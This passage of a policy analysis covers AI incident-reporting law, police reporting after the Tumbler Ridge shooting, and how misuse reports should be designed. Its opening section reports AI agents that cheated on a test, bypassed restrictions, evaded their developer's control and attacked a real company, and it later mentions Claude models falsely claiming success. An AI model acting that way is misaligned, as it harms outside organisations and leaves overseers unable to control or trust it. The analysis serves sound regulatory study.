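This was a malfunction, since no person was trying to do harm. Arnold and Llerena checked it against the state definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth kind of incident, which involves deception, could apply. The agents had cheated on a test and bypassed restrictions, but public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide this. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking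 on set tasks and, as far as anyone knows, did not expect an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk," would be the hardest to meet, because the breach caused little financial damage and no injuries. But a breach can reveal a large risk while doing little harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, both of which are in the states' definition of catastrophic risk. Deception may be harder to prove, since only OpenAI has the records that could show it. In any case, a careful lawyer could have told OpenAI that it did not need to report.

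A report might not have added much to the summary OpenAI had already published voluntarily. The states ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public still did not know how secure the sandbox had been, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, how quickly it warned Hugging Face, or whether it had seen similar behavior before.

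The state might instead learn of such an event from the summaries that large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. These summaries cover any assessment a developer makes of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. However, the law sets no minimum standard for these assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company can avoid reporting bad news under a rule like this by assessing its models less thoroughly.

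According to Merken and Scarcella, Anthropic later reported that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Outside researchers identified further incidents that allegedly involved OpenAI-linked agents. Another hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, at a German website, came to light around the start of September.

### Does the EU duty apply during testing?

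The AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, but it does not exempt real-world testing. MLex (2026) reported a dispute over whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes from an exempt test and attacks a real system. The Commission said that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty." He said the Act needs updating if the exemption does cover such incidents.

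Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that escapes. Uuk's reading fits the exemption's purpose, which is to let companies experiment without putting outsiders at risk. It also extends the Act less far than the Commission's suggestion would. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Act could apply to a company's most advanced models months before their release, even if they have not escaped.

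By signing the code, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle," which must include testing, so they would have trouble relying on the exemption. But the code is a way of complying with the Act. If the Act does not apply to a model in testing, the AI Office probably could not fine a signatory for failing to report what that model did.

### What the authorities have received

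Starting January 1, 2027, California must publish anonymized summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Until then, the public will learn little about how these reporting systems work in practice, because the reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests. If OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to California, the public would know only if the company or the state chose to say so.

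The EU's reporting duty has applied since August 2025 to models released from that date, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published a form for incident reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

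By early September 2026, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. MLex called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act. The requests show that the Commission is willing to use its new powers, but they are little evidence about the reporting duty itself, because a regulator may ask for information either because companies have reported something or because they have not.

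Accounts differ on what the Commission could do next. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex that the Commission can impose nothing beyond fines and cannot keep a model off the European market. But the overview of the code lists model recalls among the Commission's enforcement actions.

### How wide should the trigger be?

Arnold and Llerena want the states to require reports of many more events. A developer often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk to the public until someone has investigated it. They argue that the law should require a report before those answers are known, so that the report starts the investigation. They want developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security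 failures. Arnold and Llerena think this would add little work because the states ask for so little in each report.

Businesses have long objected that broad triggers produce too many reports. The Chamber (2023), a business lobby, predicted that proposed changes to a cybersecurity rule from New York's Department of Financial Services would lead companies to overreport, and it asked for a threshold based on how much an event matters. The same department will receive reports under RAISE. Overreporting would be worse for AI misuse, because most of what a safety classifier flags is innocent.

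There is also a political argument for starting small. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest state bills became law while the strictest ones failed. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach," much narrower than the bill the governor had vetoed the year before. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's strategy as starting with structured transparency and building evidence for future regulation. That is a good reason to keep penalties low and forms short, but a weak reason to require reports only in rare cases, because so few reports would provide very little of that evidence.

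The states' trigger is narrow but unclear, even though clarity should be the main advantage of a narrow rule. Lawyers could argue for weeks over "meaningful human oversight" or "deceptive techniques." A rule would be easier to apply if its trigger were something a developer can confirm, such as a model, or a person using one, having broken into another organization's computers. If the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's study of hacking are a rough guide to how many cases its investigators confirm in a year, such a rule would produce hundreds of reports a year from a large developer, few enough for an agency to read. The code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest to this, although companies can still argue about what is "serious."

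New York could move in this direction without passing another law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows the new office to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in March, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions in SB 53 that determine which models and developers the law covers. That requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

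## When should a developer warn the police about a user?

None of these laws requires a developer to call the police about a user who seems to be planning a shooting, so the company decides. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to report a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and about eight months later she killed eight people. Canadian politicians have argued since the shooting about whether companies should make this decision.

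### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. Over several days, her posts had described scenarios of gun violence, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, summarizes the Journal's reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities."

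At the time, OpenAI reported a user only if its reviewers found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others," a threshold quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The company says its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning. When BetaKit wrote about the case in February 2026, OpenAI had not given the conversations to the Canadian government or the public, so outsiders could not judge whether the reviewers had applied the threshold correctly.

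On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and wounded 25 others before killing herself. OpenAI staff met a provincial official the next day to discuss opening a Canadian office and did not mention the account. On February 12, they asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

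The police already knew the shooter well. Robert Diab writes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that officers had made several mental-health calls to her home and that she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, and their lawful owner, who was not the shooter, had petitioned to get them back.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that the shooting "could have been prevented," but no one can know that. The police had a good deal of evidence that the shooter was a risk, and it had not been enough. But they did not have the conversations, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI was unaware of the hospital stays and the guns. Someone with both sets of facts would have had much more reason to worry than either the police or OpenAI did.

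### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on February 24 and came away disappointed. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, sent them a letter listing changes. Mental-health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases. A user no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider reporting them to the police. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

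That is hard to reconcile with the word "imminent." OpenAI's description of the rule from April 2026 drops the words "serious physical" but still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." The attack was about eight months away when OpenAI banned the account, which is not imminent on an ordinary reading. A reviewer who applied the old test strictly might have been right not to call the police. If OpenAI would now report the same account, it must be reading "imminent" quite loosely. That may well be an improvement, but it makes the published wording a poor guide to what the company will do.

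The date of the change also matters, because if the new criteria took effect before February 10, OpenAI already had a rule under which it would have reported the shooter but had not applied it to old cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago." Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* notes that the outlet asked exactly when the new criteria took effect, and that OpenAI had not answered similar questions the day before. In early March, chief executive Sam Altman assured Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that the company would now apply the new criteria to old cases.

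OpenAI sometimes warns people other than the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may notify the parent when its system and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. In April it was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact. These warnings can have a lower threshold because a mistaken message to a parent usually does less damage than a mistaken visit from armed officers. They are little use when the user has no linked parent or trusted contact, or when the parent or contact is the one in danger.

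Other developers' thresholds are difficult to compare with OpenAI's. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said in paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026) that every AI company sets its own policy on when to inform the police. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate," but users and police cannot tell from this how dangerous a conversation has to be. OpenAI's rule is more specific, but it is easy to miss. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI's page on how it enforces its rules, lists warnings and account restrictions but does not mention reports to the police.

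### Canada's response

Canadian privacy law allows but does not require a business to disclose personal information to the authorities if it believes there is a risk of significant harm or that someone will break the law. After the February meeting, Solomon said he expected companies to report "credible warning signs" quickly rather than review them internally. Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation if OpenAI did not change its practices very soon.

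Eby wanted a legal duty from the start. He called for a national minimum threshold that every AI company would have to follow, and described OpenAI's new promises as "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge." Vincent Paquin, a psychiatrist at McGill University, suggested California's SB 53 as a model. SB 53 would be a poor model for this purpose because it does not cover shootings that a user plans with a chatbot's help.

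The federal government introduced *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* on June 10, 2026. It would regulate both social media and AI chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. It would not require any company to call the police. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, quotes the provisions that come closest:

- Companies would have to publish "the criteria and processes, if any" that they use to decide whether to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury. They would also have to publish how many notifications they made and in what circumstances.
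- If a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being.
- After five years, a review would recommend whether to make notifying the police compulsory.

Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria could apparently comply by admitting that it has none. The duty to interrupt would help a frightened or suicidal user who is willing to talk to someone, but a user determined to attack a school can close the window, and the duty does not require the company to tell anyone.

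British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but regretted that it lacked the police-reporting requirement the province had requested. She said Marc Miller, the culture minister responsible for the bill, had told her the government wanted guidelines on what companies should report, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The commission would have the power to issue them, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. Guidelines could set a national reporting threshold without a vote in Parliament, though companies would presumably have more room to depart from them than from a statute.

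Parliament has not passed the bill. As of December 5, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Most of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech. Miller cited Tumbler Ridge in his testimony and said he was open to amendments. The government has a majority, so a duty to notify the police is unlikely to be added unless he supports it.

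### The lawsuits and the therapist's duty

Courts could create a duty before Parliament does. On September 2, teachers, students and a principal who were at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School during the shooting sued OpenAI in federal court in California. They allege that the company knew the suspect was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Thirty new plaintiffs have brought the total to 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, as Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported.

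British Columbia brought its own case later in September over the failure to notify authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province also sued in California, and alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised after the shooting (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). The survivors' central claim, that OpenAI knew of a plan, contradicts O'Leary's account, and the conversations should show which is correct.

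American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's violence. The best-known exception comes from California. In 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family, and about two months later he killed her.

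In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim when they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. The phrase "should have concluded" worried therapists because a jury could decide after a killing that they should have foreseen it. California's legislature later limited their liability to cases in which the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. It also protected therapists from liability if they make reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

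In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a psychiatrist who had examined an accused man for the defence wanted to disclose the man's plan to kill. Canada's Supreme Court allowed disclosure where there is a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. A threat could count as imminent even if it concerned some time in the future, as long as it was serious and clear enough to create a sense of urgency. If OpenAI openly adopted this reading, its promise to report an account like the shooter's would make more sense.

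| Rule | What triggers it | Who gets the warning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | An imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | Police |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user does not state target, means and timing | Police |
| Bill C-34, as introduced | A user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person | Nobody; the chatbot directs the user to a crisis service |
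| California therapists | A patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim | The victim and the police |

A therapist knows things about a patient that a developer usually doesn't know about a user. Diab points out that clinicians judge a threat by the patient's intent, capability and inclination, drawing on psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons as well as what the patient says. A therapist can also ask what a remark meant and watch how the patient reacts. A reviewer at OpenAI reads a stranger's conversation with a chatbot after it has happened, and the stranger may be writing a novel.

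The developer does have one advantage, an exact record of what the user typed, which may include things they would never tell a therapist. But there is no profession of chat reviewers whose standards a court could apply, so a jury asked what OpenAI "should have" concluded would have little to judge by except what happened afterward. For that reason, California's later rule is a better model for AI companies than the original *Tarasoff* ruling. It is unclear whether the later rule would have covered Tumbler Ridge, because the public does not know whether the shooter's posts identified any victims.

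### Would a legal duty work?

Eby makes two main arguments for a duty. The first is that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds," especially when they face no apparent consequences for missing them. A company that reports its customers risks losing them, while the harm from not reporting falls on people who may never have used its product. A legal threshold would at least let an elected parliament decide how much privacy to trade for safety.

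A national threshold would not make companies' decisions uniform, however. About a dozen OpenAI employees disagreed about the same account under the same written rule. Reviewers at five companies applying a national threshold would disagree at least as much, because deciding what is "credible" means judging a person they have never met. The law could set the wording and let a regulator check the decisions, but company employees would still make them.

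Eby also argues that a clear threshold would protect companies from privacy complaints, since they would be "just following the law." This benefit is real but smaller than it sounds, because Canadian law already permits disclosure when there is a risk of significant harm. Parliament could also protect companies that report in good faith without making reporting mandatory.

The most serious objection is that companies would report too much. If a company can be fined for missing a real threat but not for making a needless report, it will report whenever it is in doubt. Real attackers are so rare among chatbot users that even accurate screening flags mostly innocent people. Laidlaw says police lack the capacity to receive every suspicion. A proposal to require reports to law enforcement came up during work on Canada's online safety legislation in 2021, but the government dropped it after heavy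 criticism.

According to an Epoch Times article on C-34's chatbot rules, even the current bill would push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them, because its obligations are unclear and its fines reach 3 percent of global revenue. The bill does create that incentive, but a duty to report would create a stronger one. As introduced, the bill would penalize a company for failing to publish its criteria or interrupt a dangerous conversation, but not for deciding against calling the police.

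Needless reports also hurt the people they name. Sharon Bauer, a Toronto privacy lawyer, warned in a Global News report republished by Q107 that a threshold below "imminent" could stigmatize people who were never a danger. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people type into chatbots, including messages from people with mental-health problems. OpenAI has said that too much enforcement can distress young people and their families. And if users come to expect that sharing a dark thought may bring police to their door, as Diab warns, some will stop confiding in chatbots. Whether that is a loss depends on where they turn instead, which nobody seems to have measured.

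Diab's main argument against a duty to report is that AI companies lack the context to tell a real threat from a fantasy. This is true, but Tumbler Ridge shows why it may also be a reason to report, since the police had the context that OpenAI lacked. If reports go only to people who can look up a history of violence, hospital stays or access to guns, the company only has to notice that a case needs their attention, and they can judge whether the threat is real.

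Some commentators have therefore proposed an independent body of threat-assessment professionals that would receive reports from AI companies and pass on only the serious ones. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency that works this way. Diab objects that the system would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. The objection has some force, because a specialist body could encourage companies to scan more. But OpenAI was already doing that scanning in June 2025, when no law required it to report what it found, so the choice now is what to do with the few cases that worry a trained reviewer.

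Laidlaw would include some threats that are not imminent. She thinks the police should investigate if a company has real concerns about people's safety, but she admits that such a rule is very hard to write without opening "the floodgates." One way would be to tie the duty to what reviewers concluded, as California partly does by requiring a threat that the patient has communicated. A company would then break the law if its own trained staff judged a threat credible and it did not tell the police, but it would not be liable for every warning sign that looks obvious in hindsight.

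A company could escape a duty based on its actual conclusions by reviewing less. Brian McQuinn, who co-directs a research center on AI and conflict at the University of Regina, told Global News that social media companies cut their safety teams and found they could get away with it. "If you don't know, then you can't be held responsible," he said. The duty would therefore need a companion rule on how much reviewing a company must do, and the commission that C-34 would create is the obvious body to write it.

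### Publishing the thresholds instead

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that companies should first publish the standards they use to escalate a case, along with yearly totals of their disclosures to governments and police. If those standards prove too strict, he argues, the government can then work on uniform ones. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference with a chatbot. Based on what he had heard, he also said OpenAI's original process "sounds quite reasonable."

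C-34 largely follows this approach, and Geist has praised that part of the bill. Eby objects that publishing a bad threshold does not make it a better one. If OpenAI had been required to publish its rule in early 2025, its reviewers would probably have made the same decision in June. Disclosure would still have helped by giving ministers and police a chance to object to the word "imminent" before that decision. Instead, Solomon had to call executives to Ottawa after eight deaths to find out how the process worked.

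In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes call for a regulator that can examine companies' safety decisions and enforce its rules, with compulsory risk assessments and published plans for reducing the risks. Although they are among the strongest critics of self-regulation, they do not support the duty that Eby wants. They too warn against starting with police reports, which raise constitutional and privacy problems and draw attention away from how companies design their chatbots.

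The figures C-34 would produce could help settle the dispute if the commission asks for the right ones. The number of police notifications is hard to interpret alone, since 500 a year could result from careful work or panic. The commission would learn more from how many accounts a company banned for violence without telling the police, and how often a notification led officers to someone dangerous. McQuinn wants similar data on the people companies have removed for threats and on whether anyone followed up. OpenAI could publish the first figure now, but the second would have to come from the police.

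Canada will probably wait some time for either. Geist (2026), *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, describes a House of Commons debate in which a Conservative member said the government itself estimated that the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to be appointed and start issuing rules and guidance. Even if Parliament passes the bill early in 2027, the review of whether to make police notification compulsory would not come before about 2032.

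## What should a misuse report contain?

OpenAI has promised to report more cases to Canadian police, and Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about malicious activity. Neither promise specifies what a report must include. Governments and companies have decades of experience with similar reports, much of it with reports that nobody could use.

Four older reporting duties are the most useful comparisons. US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline. Banks must send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store content for their users, to tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety.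 The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require US operators of critical infrastructure to report serious hacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| | Child-abuse reports | Bank reports | Article 18 | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Awareness of suspected abuse material, enticement or child sex trafficking | A suspicious transaction, generally of $5,000 or more | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | A qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment |
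| Deadline | As soon as reasonably possible | 30 days, or 60 without a suspect | "Promptly" | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a ransom payment |
| Recipient | NCMEC, which passes reports to police | FinCEN, whose database police can search | Police or courts of the country concerned | CISA |
| Latest volume | 21.3 million in 2025 | 4.8 million in fiscal 2025 | 1,773 to German federal police in 2024 | None yet |

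The first two volumes come from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* and FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The third comes from the German federal government's report to parliament, *Bericht über die Art und Anzahl der dem Bundeskriminalamt gemeldeten Straftaten*.

CIRCIA has no figures because its rules are not final. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish them and sent them to the White House on October 1, 2026, where they were still pending in November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Unlike the other three duties, CIRCIA has the victim make the report, and a victim would rarely know that the attacker had used Claude, but a developer's report could include that information.

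### Trigger and standard of suspicion

The simplest trigger for a report is a fixed threshold. US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, however innocent they look, and they filed 21.5 million cash reports in fiscal 2025. Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) cites a Government Accountability Office (GAO) finding that law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4 percent of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023. The AI equivalent, a report for every request that a classifier blocks, would take little effort to produce and would be easy to ignore.

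A trigger that depends on suspicion produces fewer reports but takes much more work. The banks surveyed for the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. The institute, a lobby group, estimates that each report takes a bank 21.41 hours, while FinCEN estimates 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*.

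Legislators can also name particular crimes. The REPORT Act of 2024 added online enticement and child sex trafficking to what companies must report to NCMEC. In 2025, enticement reports rose 158 percent and trafficking reports rose 323 percent. NCMEC believes the trafficking figures now give a more realistic picture of the crime. By contrast, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report "any user misuse," in the words of the Future of Life Institute. That requirement is about as broad as the June 30 letter's "any malicious activity."

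Even a precise trigger doesn't settle how sure a company must be before it reports. US companies must report child-abuse material only when they actually know about it, and the law does not require them to search for it. This protects privacy but gives companies an incentive to look less. Banks must report what they have "reason to suspect," which removes that incentive but lets an examiner second-guess them years later.

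Under Article 18 of the DSA, "any information giving rise to a suspicion" is enough to require a report. BSA's *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA* (2026), a software industry group's submission to the European Commission, says companies cannot tell when this duty begins or whether it covers harm that happened months ago. They also have to know the criminal law of 27 countries. BSA represents the companies that would have to file reports, but the Commission also acknowledged in its questions that parts of the article were open to interpretation.

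For AI misuse, reasonable belief after a trained person reviews the case would be a better standard than any of these. CIRCIA also uses reasonable belief but doesn't require a review first. The standard would still need a specific trigger, such as a break-in at another organization, and a minimum amount of review.

### Why fines produce defensive reports

A fine for failing to report misuse can give a company a strong incentive to report when in doubt. Suppose a report costs $2,000 in staff time, and the fine for failing to report a real case is $1 million. A company that cared only about money would report whenever the expected fine exceeded the cost of the report, which happens when the probability that the case is real is above 0.2 percent ($2,000 divided by $1 million). At that probability, 499 reports in 500 would be false alarms.

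This assumes that every missed case comes to light. If only one in ten does, the break-even probability rises to 2 percent, and 49 in 50 reports would still be needless. Even if the company were fined $10,000 for each needless report and every missed case came to light, it would still report anything with a probability above about 1.2 percent.

Banks behave roughly as this arithmetic predicts. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* attributes defensive filing mainly to fear of criticism from examiners, and quotes an investigator's complaint that "if everything is important, then nothing is important." The fear is reasonable, since FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025. Raising the dollar threshold would not help much. According to GAO, doubling it from $5,000 would have cut suspicious activity reports by only 21 percent in 2018.

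Few suspicious activity reports seem to lead to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Among the banks in the 2017 survey that kept track, the median was 4 percent. If that figure and the estimate of 21 hours are both right, banks do about 535 hours of work for each report that an investigator asks about. Both numbers come from a lobby that wants fewer reports, and the 4 percent figure is nine years old, but there is little better evidence. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) quotes a GAO finding that most agencies do not collect data on how they use the reports or whether the reports affect a case.

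FinCEN responds that investigators search the reports later. Officials ran more than 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found that 88.6 percent of the cases it opened that year had at least one filing about the main subject. A report that seemed worthless when it was filed can matter years later, when the same name turns up in another case. The bank that filed it would never hear about this, because the investigator would have no need to contact the bank.

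This is a good argument for keeping a database, but it does not show that many criminals are caught because of the reports. A filing about a suspect may have added nothing to the case. Only 11.7 percent of the IRS unit's new investigations began with a filing of any kind, or about 300 of the 2,631 that the Cato Institute (2026), a critic of the system, estimated the unit opened in 2025. Hundreds of other agencies also use the data. The reports are more useful for looking up suspects in existing investigations than for starting new ones.

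An archive of AI misuse reports would also be harder to search than one of bank reports, and more intrusive. Bank reports contain names, account numbers and amounts, which are easy to match across cases. Server addresses and malicious files are easy to match too, but chatbot transcripts are not. Transcripts may also include details of users' health and marriages, or their unfinished writing. If a government wants a searchable archive, it should hold the technical identifiers and leave the conversations with the developer until an investigator has a reason to ask for them.

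Germany has the opposite problem. From October 2023 through December 2024, very large platforms sent its federal police only 95 notices under Article 18, while one German chat service, Knuddels, sent 752. Yet in 2024 alone, the same police received 127,359 child-abuse reports from very large platforms through NCMEC. Unlike Article 18, the American reporting duty has a clear subject, one recipient and a standard form. The German government likewise suspects that Article 18's vague list of crimes and the choice of channels partly explain the low number of notices.

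Few notices arrived, but the police judged 71 percent of those from 2024 relevant to their work. A frontier-AI law should try to keep that level of relevance while producing more reports. A regulator could fine a developer for not running a proper review or for ignoring its own reviewers' conclusions, rather than for each case it misses.

### Deadline and recipient

Banks get 30 days to report suspicious activity because most money laundering is slow. But stolen money moves within hours, so FinCEN has a separate Rapid Response Program for it. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million through the program in fiscal 2025, and FinCEN's partners froze half of it.

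Reporting quickly leads to mistakes, such as repeating Claude's false claims of success in the espionage campaign of September 2025. State and EU AI laws mostly set shorter deadlines for worse harm. A better approach would be to ask for two reports: a short one within 24 hours of a reviewer confirming that somebody is in danger or that an attack is under way, and a full one about two weeks later. Non-urgent cases would need only the full report.

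Urgent reports have to look different from ordinary ones. NCMEC identified more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025, about one in 400. Companies had flagged some of these as urgent, but NCMEC's staff and systems had to find others among millions of reports.

Choosing who receives reports involves a similar tradeoff. A single clearinghouse can develop expertise, require one standard form and notice when two companies report the same person. But it adds a step before police see a report, and it concentrates a lot of sensitive information in one place. Several recipients can act faster in the areas each knows best, but the reporting company has to work out which ones to notify. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that one hack at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

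Article 18 requires companies to send notices to the country concerned, if they can identify it. Germany named its Federal Criminal Police Office as the central recipient but cannot make companies send notices there, so notices may go elsewhere and never be counted in the statistics. For 2024, the office could identify the responsible local police force in only 64 percent of cases, largely because the notices were poor.

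Frontier developers, like the companies that report to NCMEC, have users all over the world. In 2025, 77 percent of CyberTipline reports involved uploads by users outside the United States, and NCMEC had links to police in 170 countries and territories. A promise to inform "the US government" gives no guidance on a user in Brazil who is threatening a school there. A clearinghouse with NCMEC's foreign contacts would be the best main recipient, provided developers could call local police directly when a life is at risk.

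### What makes a report usable?

US law largely lets companies decide which details to include in a CyberTipline report. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives police enough information to act on, usually details about the user, the imagery and a possible location. NCMEC labels the rest "informational," either because they lack those details or because the image is viral and many people have already reported it.

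In 2025, more than 10 percent of the industry's reports contained too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offense had happened. More than half of the reports from the AI companies Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI had this problem.

In the most extreme case, Amazon's AI services sent more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images found in AI training data, and none contained actionable information about an offender or victim. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said the data came from third parties. Amazon also said it had told NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable, and that it used a separate channel so they would not dilute its other reports.

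The CyberTipline form has a "Generative AI" checkbox that companies tick for different reasons, according to research interviews that Stanford CIS describes. Nearly 80 percent of the reports with this label in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse material, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. Amazon's software had matched old images, but for months news coverage treated the total number of labeled reports as a count of new AI-made images. A misuse report therefore needs separate fields for what the person did and what the model did.

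NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 133,000 further reports from 2025 that mentioned AI without enough detail to show how anyone had used it. Companies also rarely label the AI-generated files they send. Between 2023 and 2025, they marked about 11,000 as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff found more than 158,000.

Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed police officers, company staff and others for their 2024 study *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They concluded that the number of reports was a smaller problem for police than the difficulty of ranking them. Two reports could look the same, each describing one uploaded file, until an investigation showed that one of the uploaders was abusing a child. Companies made ranking harder by leaving fields empty and by not marking images that people had shared as jokes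 or in outrage. Because of court rulings on searches, it also matters whether an employee looked at the file before the company sent it.

The same thing would happen with AI misuse. If hundreds of reports contained only "user requested malware", the police couldn't tell which to open first. They would need to know whether the code worked, whether the user had a target and whether anyone had been harmed.

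Standard vocabulary also helps. CISA's new form, released on November 9, includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. It uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of hacking methods, to describe the attacker's behavior. If a victim and a developer both use those terms to report the same attack, CISA is more likely to recognize it as the same attack.

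### Liability, secrecy and feedback

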